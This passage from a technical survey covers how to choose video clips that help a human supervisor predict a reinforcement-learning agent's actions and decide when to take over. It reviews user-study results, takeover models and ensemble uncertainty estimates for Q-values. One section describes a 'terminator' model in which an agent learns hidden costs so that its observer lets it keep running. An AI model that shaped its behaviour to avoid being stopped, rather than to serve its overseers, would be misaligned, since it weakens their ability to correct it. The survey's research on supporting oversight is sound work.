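Matching the summary to the learner mattered more consistently. Each learner usually did best with a summary made for it, and a mismatch could sharply reduce accuracy. With the two gridworld summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the reward-inferring learner correctly predicted 91% of unseen actions from its own summary and 20% from the imitator's. In Pac-Man, however, it did about as well with either summary.

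In a related abstract, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), the same team (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues) looked for summaries that work tolerably for both learners. In Pac-Man, the imitator did better with reward-based summaries when their trajectories were two steps long than when they were longer. Some HIV summaries were also more robust to a mismatch than others, but in the gridworld none were. So in some tasks a designer can choose a summary that works tolerably without knowing how viewers think, but in others the designer has to find out first.

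### What people did with the summaries

*Exploring Computational User Models* included a study with 147 people. Each participant saw one summary from either the HIV simulator or the gridworld, made for either the imitator or the reward-inferring learner, and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two programs on the same nine states.

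| Summary shown | Imitating program | Reward-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV, made for reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gridworld, made for imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld, made for reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for similar blood test levels, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary made for imitation helped them significantly more (p < 0.001), by about one extra correct answer out of nine. Random guessing would have scored 0.25.

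In the gridworld, 27% of the descriptions suggested reward inference, 15% suggested imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference. How people reasoned seems to have mattered much more. Participants who described inferring a reward got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But the first group did no better with the summary made for their style of reasoning.

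So matching helped in one of the two tasks. In the HIV task, people may have done better with the imitation summary simply because it showed them more variety. It contained 12 separate states, whereas the other summary contained 12 states in runs of three, and consecutive states in a treatment are likely to resemble each other. The researchers had also picked summaries and test states on which the programs clearly benefited from matching, which favoured the hypothesis.

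People also used features that neither program had. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only tile colours mattered. Some HIV participants compared the overall shapes of the bar graphs. This may be why people did much worse than a program with a matched summary, but better in the gridworld than a program with a mismatched one. A user model can match the viewer's kind of reasoning and still mispredict what they infer because it uses different features to describe the states.

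### What the viewer already expects

Even a well-matched user model may assume that the viewer has no prior beliefs. But the supervisor in the car already has ideas about driving, and after the first clip she also has ideas about this agent. She learns nothing new from a clip that only confirms them.

Lee and colleagues argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's behaviour with the wrong alternatives. SCOT's inequalities compare it with a path that departs from the robot's policy for one action and then returns to it. But a person who has just watched the robot avoid mud is more likely to imagine it avoiding mud for the whole route. If the robot then drives through some mud because the detour is too long, she learns a great deal, since she expected it to go around.

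Their method models the person's belief as a region of reward weights she might consider possible. It samples weights from this region and works out the path she would expect under each one. It then compares those paths with what the robot does and chooses the demonstration that shrinks the region most. After each choice, it updates the region and samples again.

In an online test of the method, 216 participants watched five or seven demonstrations for each of three grid tasks and then predicted the robot's path in new environments. Overall, the method had no significant effect compared with an earlier one based on one-action departures (p = 0.49). It lowered the share of correct answers on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 and raised it on hard tests from 0.37 to 0.44. Participants also reported more mental effort.

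The loss on easy tests came from one version of the method. When the demonstrations introduced the features of the reward gradually, participants got 91% of easy tests right, about the same as with the earlier method. When the demonstrations introduced all the features at once, participants got 75% right. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. A person who can't make sense of a demonstration learns little from it, even if it would be the most informative one for an ideal learner.

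A Bayesian version of the idea appears in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*. In it, Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein represent the viewer's belief as a probability distribution over rewards and draw N samples R₁ to R_N from it. They give each possible demonstration of action a in state s the score

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, R_i)}$$

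where R* is the true reward. The score is high if the action is likely under the true reward but the viewer wouldn't expect it. If an action has a probability of 0.9 under the true reward and 0.3 on average under the viewer's samples, it scores 3. If the viewer already gives it 0.9, it scores 1. The method then plans a whole sequence of demonstrations with a high total score. The paper illustrates it on a small grid with three goals and reports that the learner's policy came closer to optimal than with baseline methods. It gives no figures for the improvement, and it leaves studies with people and comparisons with existing machine teaching methods to future work.

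In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (May 2025) tries to correct viewers' wrong expectations by showing those expectations to them. All 39 participants watched the same correct demonstrations of two grid robots, but their practice questions differed. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths were mistakes that many participants in an earlier study had made.

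The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. Thirty participants returned for a second test about a day later. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations had improved, while the control group had got slightly worse. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but with eight to twelve people per group, the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for the reward lost through wrong answers).

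The explanations are perhaps more useful. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and benefits of features, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. The 15 also tended to predict the robots better. This agrees with the 2019 gridworld results, which leaned towards reward inference, but the HIV results suggest that people may not reason the same way about every agent.

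### What reconstruction selects for the driving agent

The simplest assumption about the invented driving agent's supervisor is that she predicts the wrong action in every situation until she sees a clip of it, and that each clip corrects only her prediction for that situation. Under this assumption, her accuracy after seeing clips of two situations is the combined share of cases those situations cover.

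| Situations shown | Cases she predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| Open road, slow car ahead | 90% |
| Open road, car cutting in | 78% |
| Open road, blocked left lane | 72% |
| Slow car ahead, car cutting in | 28% |
| Slow car ahead, blocked left lane | 22% |
| Car cutting in, blocked left lane | 10% |

The reconstruction criterion selects the open road and the slow car. Importance selected the slow car and the car cutting in, but the car cutting in ranks fourth by reconstruction. If she guessed at random among the three actions in situations she hadn't seen, all the percentages would rise but their order would stay the same. Weighting by frequency puts the open road first, whether or not the agent's behaviour there matters to her. Other measures of similarity could change the ranking. Menkes and colleagues, for example, score reconstructions by the likelihood of the agent's actions and by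 its Q-values.

The blocked lane adds only two percentage points to any summary, and it would add even less for a viewer who generalises. If the blocked lane looks to her much like the open road, a clip of the agent keeping its lane on the open road will lead her to expect, correctly, that it does the same at the blocked lane.

But the result changes if the supervisor starts with sensible expectations, such as that the agent will keep its lane on the open road and brake in the other three situations. She is already right about the open road and the car cutting in, which make up 78% of cases, so clips of those would not improve her predictions. The best two clips are now the slow car, where the agent overtakes, and the blocked lane, where it fails to brake. After seeing both, she predicts every case correctly. A reconstruction criterion can therefore include the agent's mistake in the summary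 if its user model captures what she expects. She would learn from the blocked-lane clip that the agent keeps its lane there, but she could predict every action without knowing that the return is −8.

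## What it means to be uncertain about an action's outcome

A supervisor who can predict every action an agent will take may still not know how those actions will turn out. Menkes and colleagues want clips to help supervisors predict outcomes too, and suggest showing "situations characterized by high uncertainty in the outcome of different actions". The phrase has at least three possible meanings, and each would lead a program to choose different clips.

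### Spread, chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can refer to the spread of value across the possible actions, which shows how much the choice of action matters. State importance measures this spread. When a car cuts in on the invented driving agent, for example, the returns of the three actions range from −10 to 6. A person could still know all three returns exactly, so a wide spread doesn't mean that anyone is uncertain about them.

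An outcome can also be uncertain because it depends on chance, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. Suppose braking on a wet road returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected return is 5, and the variance (the average squared distance from 5) is 25. The variance is still 25 for someone who knows the odds exactly.

Finally, a person may not know the expected return, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. Suppose the supervisor knows that braking returns 0 or 10, but not how often. She thinks the chance of a 10 is either 20% or 80% and considers the two equally likely. Her total variance then has two parts:

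$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \theta]\big)$$

G is the return and θ is the unknown chance of a 10. The first part, which comes from chance, is 16. The second part, which comes from her ignorance, is 9 because the expected return could be 2 or 8. The total is 25, the same as for someone who knows that the odds are even, so we can't tell the two apart by total variance.

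Watching examples reduces only the part of her uncertainty that comes from not knowing the expected return. If she sees the car brake once and the return is 10, that part falls from 9 to 5.76. If she sees five examples and four return 10, it falls to about 0.5. The part due to chance stays at 16 however many examples she watches.

This calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample, which isn't true when a method picks clips for their content. If the method selects for crashes, the share of crashes in the summary doesn't show how often the agent crashes.

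*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of uncertainty for agents that use large language models to plan and call software tools over many steps. The paper stresses that each kind calls for a different response. If a user's request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user meant, and if the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or hand the task over. The agent can't tell which response is right from a single number that combines both kinds.

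### Whose ignorance

The agent, the viewer and the model that stands in for the viewer can each be ignorant of different things. At the blocked left lane, the driving agent estimates that keeping its lane returns 6.0, when the true return is −8. It stores only one number per action, with no measure of how far off that number might be. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models. If a designer treats one trained model as the only plausible one, the epistemic part of its uncertainty is zero by definition, so all of its uncertainty is attributed to chance, even when it comes from missing knowledge. This is one reason to train an ensemble of models and see where they disagree.

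When a car cuts in front of the agent, the agent's estimates are accurate, but its supervisor may doubt that the agent will brake. A video clip can reduce her uncertainty without changing the agent.

A program that selects clips can't observe the supervisor's uncertainty, so it has to measure the uncertainty of a model that stands in for her. A model that starts with no knowledge of driving may be very uncertain about an open road, which any driver understands. Clips of open road would then greatly reduce the model's uncertainty but hardly change the supervisor's.

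In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) modeled these beliefs separately in a task where a person and a robot fill a shopping list that only the person knows. The robot can't pick up small sweets, and the person can't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent. The robot keeps one estimate of what the person can do and another of what the person believes the robot can do. It gets extra reward when the second estimate is close to the truth, so a demonstration can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help with the shopping. For example, the robot hovers over the sweets to show that it can't pick them up.

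In a study with 28 people, four of whom the researchers excluded, participants who worked with this robot earned more in the last three of five rounds than those who worked with a standard one (p = 0.002). They also reported trusting it more (p = 0.037). The standard robot lacked both the estimates of capability and the extra reward, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from correcting people's beliefs. The method also requires the robot to have its own success rates. The driving agent lacks this information for the blocked lane, where it fails, so it couldn't warn anyone about the failure.

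### Predicting the action without predicting the result

The shopping task also shows how an action can be predictable when its result is not. Half the yellow cups are faulty, with marks that show only under ultraviolet light. The robot picks a good one 80% of the time. A person could be certain that the robot will reach for a yellow cup and still be wrong one time in five if she expects a good one. The model treats success or failure, o, as a separate step between the action and the next state:

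$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{o} P(s' \mid s, o)\, P(o \mid a)$$

The first factor describes how the world responds to a successful or failed action, and the second describes how capable the robot is. A viewer who can perfectly predict the action *a* still has to learn both.

The supervisor can also be nearly certain of the outcome without knowing which action the agent will take. If the driving agent chose its actions at random on the open road, she would guess its action wrong two times in three, but every action there returns between 9.7 and 10.

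Lin and colleagues point out that a step may be safe even when a language-model agent could do many different things there, because all of them may be valid. They also note that the agent may be wrong at a step where it nearly always does the same thing.

Knowing how often each step succeeds isn't enough to determine how often a whole run will succeed. In one example, an agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, and the run succeeds only if both do. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance, but this assumes the steps are independent. If one coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds half the time when heads is good for both, and never when heads is good for one and tails for the other. A supervisor who judges a driving agent clip by clip could misjudge its chance of completing a whole drive for the same reason.

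### A model of takeover

How much any of this matters to the supervisor depends on what she can do about it. Menkes and colleagues adapt a model from Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, which describes an agent that an observer may switch off. In the original model, each action has a hidden cost to the observer, such as a passenger's discomfort, and the costs add up over the episode. The probability that the observer stops the agent at step t is

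$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(b - \sum_{k \le t} c_k\right)}$$

Here c_k is the cost at step k and b sets how patient the observer is. If b is 3, the probability that the observer stops the agent is about 5% at a total cost of 0, 50% at 3, and 88% at 5. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. Once stopped, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. It has to learn the hidden costs from when the observer does and doesn't stop it, and then behave so that the observer lets it continue.

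Menkes and colleagues do the reverse. Their agent has finished training and its policy is fixed, so any improvement has to come from the human's choice of when to step in. At every step, the human sees the current state and can take over. If she does, she drives for h steps, the *takeover horizon*, at a *takeover cost* of c, and then the agent resumes. Her own driving policy is also fixed, so she learns only when to take over.

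For a single takeover, the gain in state s is

$$A(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\text{human}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} + \gamma^h V^{\text{agent}}(s_{t+h})\right] - c - V^{\text{agent}}(s)$$

V^agent(s) is the true expected return if the agent drives from s onwards. The expectation covers the human's h steps at the wheel and the agent's driving afterwards. She should take over when A is positive, though the exact solution would also account for later takeovers. Menkes and colleagues note that existing methods can find the best takeover rule if all the parameters are known, but the human usually doesn't know the agent's policy.

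Suppose that in the invented example a takeover lasts one step and carries a penalty of 1, and that the supervisor always picks the best action. At the blocked lane, she brakes and gets a return of 5 instead of −8, so she gains 12 after the penalty. In the other three situations, the agent already picks the best action, so she would lose 1 by taking over.

Over a longer horizon, the human may lose more than she gained by braking if she has to drive another mile and is worse than the agent at ordinary driving. Menkes and colleagues account for this by allowing the human's policy to be suboptimal too.

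A human and an agent may both act optimally but for different rewards, because designers struggle to write down what people want. The agent's Q-values could then be perfectly accurate for its own reward and still not describe the outcomes the human cares about.

### The open-road argument

Menkes and colleagues base their argument against reconstruction on the car that changes lanes for no reason on an open road. A criterion that weights states by how often the agent encounters them may use one of the few clips to show these lane changes, although a takeover there would have no benefit.

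The case against weighting by frequency alone is good. In the invented example, the simplest reconstruction criterion put the open road first, although a takeover there loses 1. But this argument considers only what a takeover would achieve. A clip's value also depends on what the viewer would do without it. Suppose the car changes lanes for no reason in one of every ten open-road situations, and this alarms the supervisor enough that she grabs the wheel each time. Open road makes up 70% of situations, so she loses an average of 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 per situation. A clip that shows her the lane changes are harmless would prevent that loss. Tennenholtz and colleagues' model covers a passenger like her, since discomfort alone can lead her to stop the agent.

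The suggestion that clips should show uncertain outcomes instead is harder to defend. Suppose the agent hits the barrier at a certain toll gate every time. Chance plays no part, and a model trained on enough recordings would predict the result confidently. A rule that selects uncertain outcomes would skip this toll gate, even though the supervisor should take over there on every trip. Her own uncertainty may also be low, if she wrongly believes that the agent can handle toll gates. A clip would then help her more there than in a situation where she already has doubts.

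Taking over from the agent may also do nothing to improve an uncertain outcome. On black ice, for example, a car may skid no matter who is driving. If the supervisor would do no better than the agent, learning the exact odds wouldn't change what she should do. Lin and colleagues make a related point with two mistakes that a language-model agent might be equally likely to make. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be, so the case for stepping in is much stronger for the email.

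A reconstruction criterion can also account for the stakes of wrong predictions if it weights each situation by its share of cases multiplied by the gap between its best and worst true returns. The car cutting in would then get a weight of 1.28, the slow car 1.00, the blocked lane 0.26 and the open road 0.21. Because the open road falls from first place to last, the open-road argument counts against weighting by frequency alone, and someone who accepts it could still aim for reconstruction. However, the blocked lane's weight would be only 0.004 if the calculation used the agent's own Q-values instead of the true returns.

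### What a summary is worth

Both criteria are substitutes for what the supervisor needs, which is to make better decisions. The value of a summary can be defined directly as the expected gain from the better decisions it allows:

$$\text{value}(S) = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[U(s, \delta_S(s)) - U(s, \delta_0(s))\big]$$

d(s) is the share of cases in situation s. In each situation, the supervisor either takes over or leaves the agent alone. Her decision is δ₀(s) without the summary and δ_S(s) after she has seen it. U is the true expected return of that decision, minus the takeover cost if she takes over. This is close to what decision theorists call the *value of information*, which Lin and colleagues trace to a 1966 paper by Howard.

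Suppose the supervisor trusts the agent everywhere except when a car cuts in. She expects the agent to brake then, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will keep its lane. If she leaves it alone, she expects a return of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4. If she takes over and brakes, she gets 6 − 1 = 5, so she takes over. She would do the same if she thought the chance was anything above one in sixteen. But the agent would have braked anyway, so she loses 1 each time. If a clip of the agent braking removes her doubt, it is worth 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 per situation.

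She expects the agent to brake at the blocked lane, so she doesn't take over. She would take over if a clip showed it keeping its lane and ran long enough to show how bad the outcome is. That clip is worth 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. Clips of the open road and the slow car wouldn't change her decisions, so they are worth nothing.

| Situations shown | Expected gain per situation |
|---|---|
| Car cutting in, blocked left lane | 0.32 |
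| Blocked left lane, and either open road or slow car | 0.24 |
| Car cutting in, and either open road or slow car | 0.08 |
| Open road, slow car | 0 |

Selecting by importance chose the clips of the slow car and the car cutting in, which are worth 0.08 together. The simplest reconstruction criterion chose the open road and the slow car, which are worth nothing to her. A reconstruction criterion that accounted for her expectations would include the blocked lane, the only place where she predicts the wrong action. But if it counted only correct predictions, it would assign no value to the clip of the car cutting in, because she already predicts that the agent will brake. She intervenes there because she still has some doubt about that prediction.

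These values depend heavily on what the supervisor expects the agent to do. If she expected it to brake behind the slow car, she would take the wheel and overtake, because that returns 9 − 1 = 8 and she expects only 7 from braking. But the agent would have overtaken without her and earned 9, so taking the wheel loses 1. The slow-car clip would then be worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 to her, more than the clip of the car cutting in.

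The clips' values also depend on c, the penalty for a takeover. The blocked-lane clip is worth 0.02 × (13 − c). The clip of the car cutting in is worth 0.08 × c if she is nervous enough to intervene without it. The two are equal when c is 2.6. If c is higher and she would still intervene, reassuring her is worth more than warning her.

A summary can also do harm. Suppose she sees the agent fail at the blocked lane and stops trusting it on the open road too, because the two look alike to her. She then takes over needlessly in 70% of cases and loses 0.70 per situation, more than the 0.24 she gains at the blocked lane.

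Calculating these values requires the true returns and a model of how the supervisor decides. A program usually has neither, which is the best argument for using uncertainty as a guide. Even if the program can't determine that the return at the blocked lane is −8, it may be able to detect that the agent's estimate of 6 is unreliable.

### Choosing demonstrations to correct a belief

*Show Me What You Can Do* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) chooses demonstrations by their effect on what the viewer believes a robot can do. The robot and a person clear objects from a table, but the robot's arm can reach only part of the table. Before they start, the person watches the arm make a few movements, a step called *capability calibration*.

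The user model gives each point on the table a probability that the viewer thinks the arm can reach it. After each movement, the probability rises for points near the path of the robot's hand, relative to points further away. The planner looks for a smooth movement through places the arm can reach but the viewer probably thinks it can't. It repeats this after every demonstration, so each new movement tends to cover areas the earlier ones missed. The hand can only visit points within its reach, so viewers have to infer the limits from where it doesn't go.

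In an online study, 202 people each saw four demonstrations of each of three simulated robots, then marked where they thought the robot could reach. One comparison group saw movements planned as if the viewer's beliefs never changed, and another saw the robot's hand visit one new point after another. The overlap between participants' answers and the robots' true reach was 65% higher with the new method than in the first comparison group, and 32% higher than in the second.

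The benefit for teamwork was less clear. Each team had to clear four objects and did best if the person picked up the two that the robot couldn't reach. Teams trained with the new method earned more than those trained with the unchanging model, but not significantly more than those shown the point-by-point movements. How well people knew the robot's reach correlated only weakly with how much their team earned (r = 0.203). People's ratings of how far they could rely on the robot had almost no relation to how well they actually relied on it (r = 0.019).

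This may be because the method's goal counts errors about every point on the table equally, including points where no object will ever lie. A demonstration can correct many false beliefs without changing which object anyone picks up.

### Choosing examples to improve a decision

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) comes closer to capturing the decision value of a summary. It studies people who can either answer a question themselves or let an AI system answer it. Each example teaches the person which to do in similar cases, and the method chooses the examples that most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together.

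Their user model starts with a rule for when the person already relies on the AI. Each teaching example replaces that rule within a certain radius, so that cases similar enough to the example follow its lesson and all others follow the old rule. The method works like this:

1. For each recorded case, work out whether the person or the AI is expected to make the smaller error.
2. Try each possible example with each possible radius, and calculate the total error if the person learned that lesson.
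3. Keep the example and radius that reduce the error most, and repeat until the teaching set is full.

The radius matters because overgeneralising from a demonstration can make it harmful, as could happen with the blocked-lane clip. A stricter version of the method allows only regions in which the same decision is right for every recorded case. This version provably achieves at least 63% of the error reduction of the best set of the same size.

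Mozannar and colleagues compared their method in simulation with a baseline that chose examples for predicting where the AI makes mistakes. This baseline is closer to reconstruction because it doesn't account for where the person makes mistakes. In a setting where the simulated person was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often, the stricter version of their method did better than this baseline and the others.

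Another simulation removed some of the information the method uses. With full information and 30 examples, the simulated person's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best possible. The gap was 6.9 points when the method lacked the person's starting rule, but 13.5 points when it lacked information about where the person makes mistakes. With no teaching, the gap was 16.7 points. For the supervisor in the car, this suggests that how well she drives may matter more to the method than what she currently thinks of the agent.

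The study with people used passages from Wikipedia and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. It had 150 crowdworkers in three groups of 50. One group studied nine examples chosen by the new method, and another studied examples chosen by an older method. Neither group could see the AI's answer when deciding whether to use it. The third group had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

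The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the final answers matched the correct ones. People trained with the new method scored 58.2 overall, against 57.6 for the untrained group. Trained people scored higher on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The comparison is hard to interpret because only the untrained group saw the AI's answers. Training may have made up for not seeing them, or it may have had little effect.

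Half of the 50 people trained with the new method worked out the right lessons, such as which topics the AI was bad at. With the older method, only 14 did. Those who learned the right lessons from the new method scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The lessons may have caused this difference, but more careful workers may also have been better at both finding the lessons and answering questions.

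The researchers also chose the nine examples without any information about where the participants made mistakes, although the simulation had shown that this information was the most important input. So the study doesn't test the method at its best.

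## Estimating uncertainty about value with ensembles and held-out data

The invented driving agent's Q-value of 6.0 at the blocked left lane is wrong, but the number alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. To estimate that uncertainty, a program can train several new networks on recordings of the agent and compare their estimates. The estimates should be close together where the recordings contain many similar cases and far apart where they contain few. Their spread can therefore be used to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more examples would reduce. Such an ensemble is easy to set up, but its networks can agree on a wrong estimate, and a program that picks clips by their spread would overlook those cases.

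### How a network learns values from recordings

A *Q-network* takes a description of a state as its input and returns an estimated Q-value for each action. Its training data are *transitions*, each made up of a state s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. The training program draws a batch of transitions at random and computes a target for each one:

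$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

It then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared gap between y and the current estimate Q(s, a), and draws another batch.

Suppose the car brakes and receives a reward of 0, the network's highest estimate in the next state is 8, and γ is 0.9. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so if the network's estimate for braking was 5, training raises it. The target is partly a guess, because the 8 is itself an estimate. But the rewards are observed, and over many rounds of training their effect spreads backwards from the later steps of an episode to the earlier ones. Programs usually compute the targets from an older copy of the network, so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment.

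This procedure is deep Q-learning, and Menkes and colleagues use it to train their ensembles.

### The agent's value and the best driver's value

The maximum in the target assumes that the driver takes the best action at every later step, but the supervisor needs to know what happens if this agent keeps driving. Suppose the car is one step away from the blocked lane and earns 1 for good progress. At the blocked lane, braking returns 5 and keeping lane returns −8. Deep Q-learning with perfect estimates gives the earlier step a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. But this agent will keep its lane, so its return will be 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Five well-trained networks would all give the approach to the blocked lane a high value, because their targets assume that the driver will brake.

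*Policy evaluation* replaces the maximum with the agent's own choice:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, train their networks this way, averaging over the policy's actions when the policy chooses at random. A program that can't query the agent's policy can use the recorded next action instead. This is the right quantity for takeover decisions because the gain from taking over depends on the return the agent would have earned by driving on.

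Menkes and colleagues describe their ensemble as an approximation of the Q-values their agent learned, which they assume they can't read directly. This choice is consistent because the agent also learned by deep Q-learning. But an agent's learned Q-values estimate the return of the best policy, so where the agent drives badly, they don't match the return it will get.

The maximum causes another problem when the recordings are fixed. The invented agent always does the same thing in the same situation, so its recordings of the open road contain no braking and no lane changes. Training never corrects the network's estimates for those actions, which can take almost any value, and the maximum picks the highest. If the network correctly estimates 6 for the recorded action but happens to estimate 9 for an action that nobody tried, the estimate for the previous step becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead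 of 5.4, and the error passes further back. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) describes how such errors compound from one update to the next. An agent that was still learning would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but a network trained on fixed recordings can't.

Policy evaluation keeps the invented values out of the targets if the agent's next action is in the recording. But if the supervisor uses the network to estimate what braking on the open road would return, she will still get a number that isn't based on any recorded example.

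### Making the networks differ

Networks that start with different random weights can all fit the same recordings and still give different answers elsewhere. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, give the variance exactly for an idealised case, an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting functions:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

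X stands for the training inputs, and Θ is the network's measure of how similar two inputs are. If there is only one training example and every input's similarity to itself is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − k², where k is the similarity between the new input and the example. The variance is then 0.19 for a state with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.96 for one with a similarity of 0.2.

The formula contains no rewards, so in this idealised case the spread shows only how far a state is from the recorded ones. It would be the same whether those recordings ended in crashes or smooth arrivals. The formula also assumes fixed training labels, whereas a Q-network trains on targets that include its own estimates. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* that ensembles of Q-networks are less well understood for this reason, although they work well in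 practice.

A program can increase the differences by giving each network its own random portion of the data. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), each transition has a 50% chance of being included in a given network's data. If the open road appears in 1,000 transitions, each network trains on about 500 of them, and all the networks reach similar estimates. If a situation appears in only one transition, about half the networks never train on it.

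Resampling can't help if the data are all alike, however. When every recorded reward is zero, any portion of the data consists of zeros, and all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states that nobody has recorded. Osband and colleagues therefore add a fixed random function to each network:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

Here f_k is the part that training adjusts, and p_k is the *prior*, a second network with fixed random weights. Training fits the sum to the targets. Suppose the target in a recorded state is 6, and two networks' priors give 3 and −2 there. The trainable parts learn 3 and 8, so both sums are 6. In a state unlike any recorded one, the priors might give 4 and −5. The trainable parts haven't learned to compensate for these values, so the two sums will probably be far apart.

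Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this recipe is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference when noise is added to the training data. For neural networks they relied on experiments, which mostly tested whether the uncertainty helped an agent find rare rewards. In a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole, only the ensemble with priors, of the methods they compared, ever earned a positive reward.

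### Measuring the spread

For M networks, the estimate and its variance are

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m(s,a), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(Q_m(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\big)^2$$

*RewardUQ* (2026) applies the same two formulas to models that score language models' answers, but uses the standard deviation instead of the variance. The divisor is M − 1 because the mean is calculated from the same predictions, which makes the squared distances from it slightly too small.

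Suppose five networks estimate the return of staying in lane at roadworks that appear only a few times in the recordings. They predict 4, 7, 6, 9 and 4. The mean is 6, the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 9 and 4, and the variance is 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5. On the open road, the same networks predict 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0, with a variance of 0.005.

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) showed this pattern in an early experiment, in which five networks learned to control a robot arm that pushes a cube to a goal. The networks' Q-values were close together when the cube and the goal were in familiar positions, but differed widely for every action when the goal was somewhere it had never been in training.

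Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the spread to trigger an automatic switch from an agent that chooses the picture quality of a streaming video to a simple, well-tested rule. They trained five value networks on one agent's experience, varying only the starting weights. At each step, the program discards the two estimates furthest from the average and measures the spread of the other three. If that measure varies too much over the last five steps, several times in a row, the simple rule takes over. Discarding two estimates makes the signal steadier, but if an unusual situation makes only one network's estimate differ from the rest, that estimate is discarded.

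### When the networks agree and are wrong

Now suppose the five networks predict 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0 for an action whose true return is 0. The variance is 0.005, exactly as on the open road, but the squared error of the mean is 36. Each prediction can be written as the true value plus an error that all the networks share plus an error of its own:

$$Q_m = Q^{\text{true}} + b + e_m$$

The shared error b shifts every prediction and the mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. *CARE-VI* (2026) makes the same point about pairs of value networks, whose disagreement can't represent an error they have in common. Training 1,000 networks instead of five would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.005.

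Networks trained on the same recordings can easily make the same errors. If the recordings don't show the road surface, none of the networks can tell ice from dry asphalt. If the recordings contain no blocked lanes, and a blocked lane looks much like an open road, all the networks will predict nearly the same return for it as for an open road.

Random priors were meant to prevent this false agreement, but the usual ones do so poorly. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten-member ensembles on a small artificial problem with clustered data. The predicted uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between clusters, both for a plain ensemble and for one with the standard random-network priors. The standard priors turned out to be nearly straight lines over the range of the data, and data on both sides of a gap are enough to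 determine a straight line. Priors built from random cosine waves kept the uncertainty in the gaps, and it grew with distance from the data. But someone has to choose how quickly the waves vary, which amounts to deciding how different two traffic situations must be before experience of one is no help in predicting the other.

### How many networks

Five predictions are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the predictions of M networks are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five networks, 47% for ten and 18% for 64. With five networks and a true variance of 1, the estimate falls between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. A program that ranks individual situations by the variance of five networks' predictions is therefore ranking them partly by noise. Averaging over many situations reduces this noise,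 but less than it would if the estimates were independent, because they all come from the same five networks.

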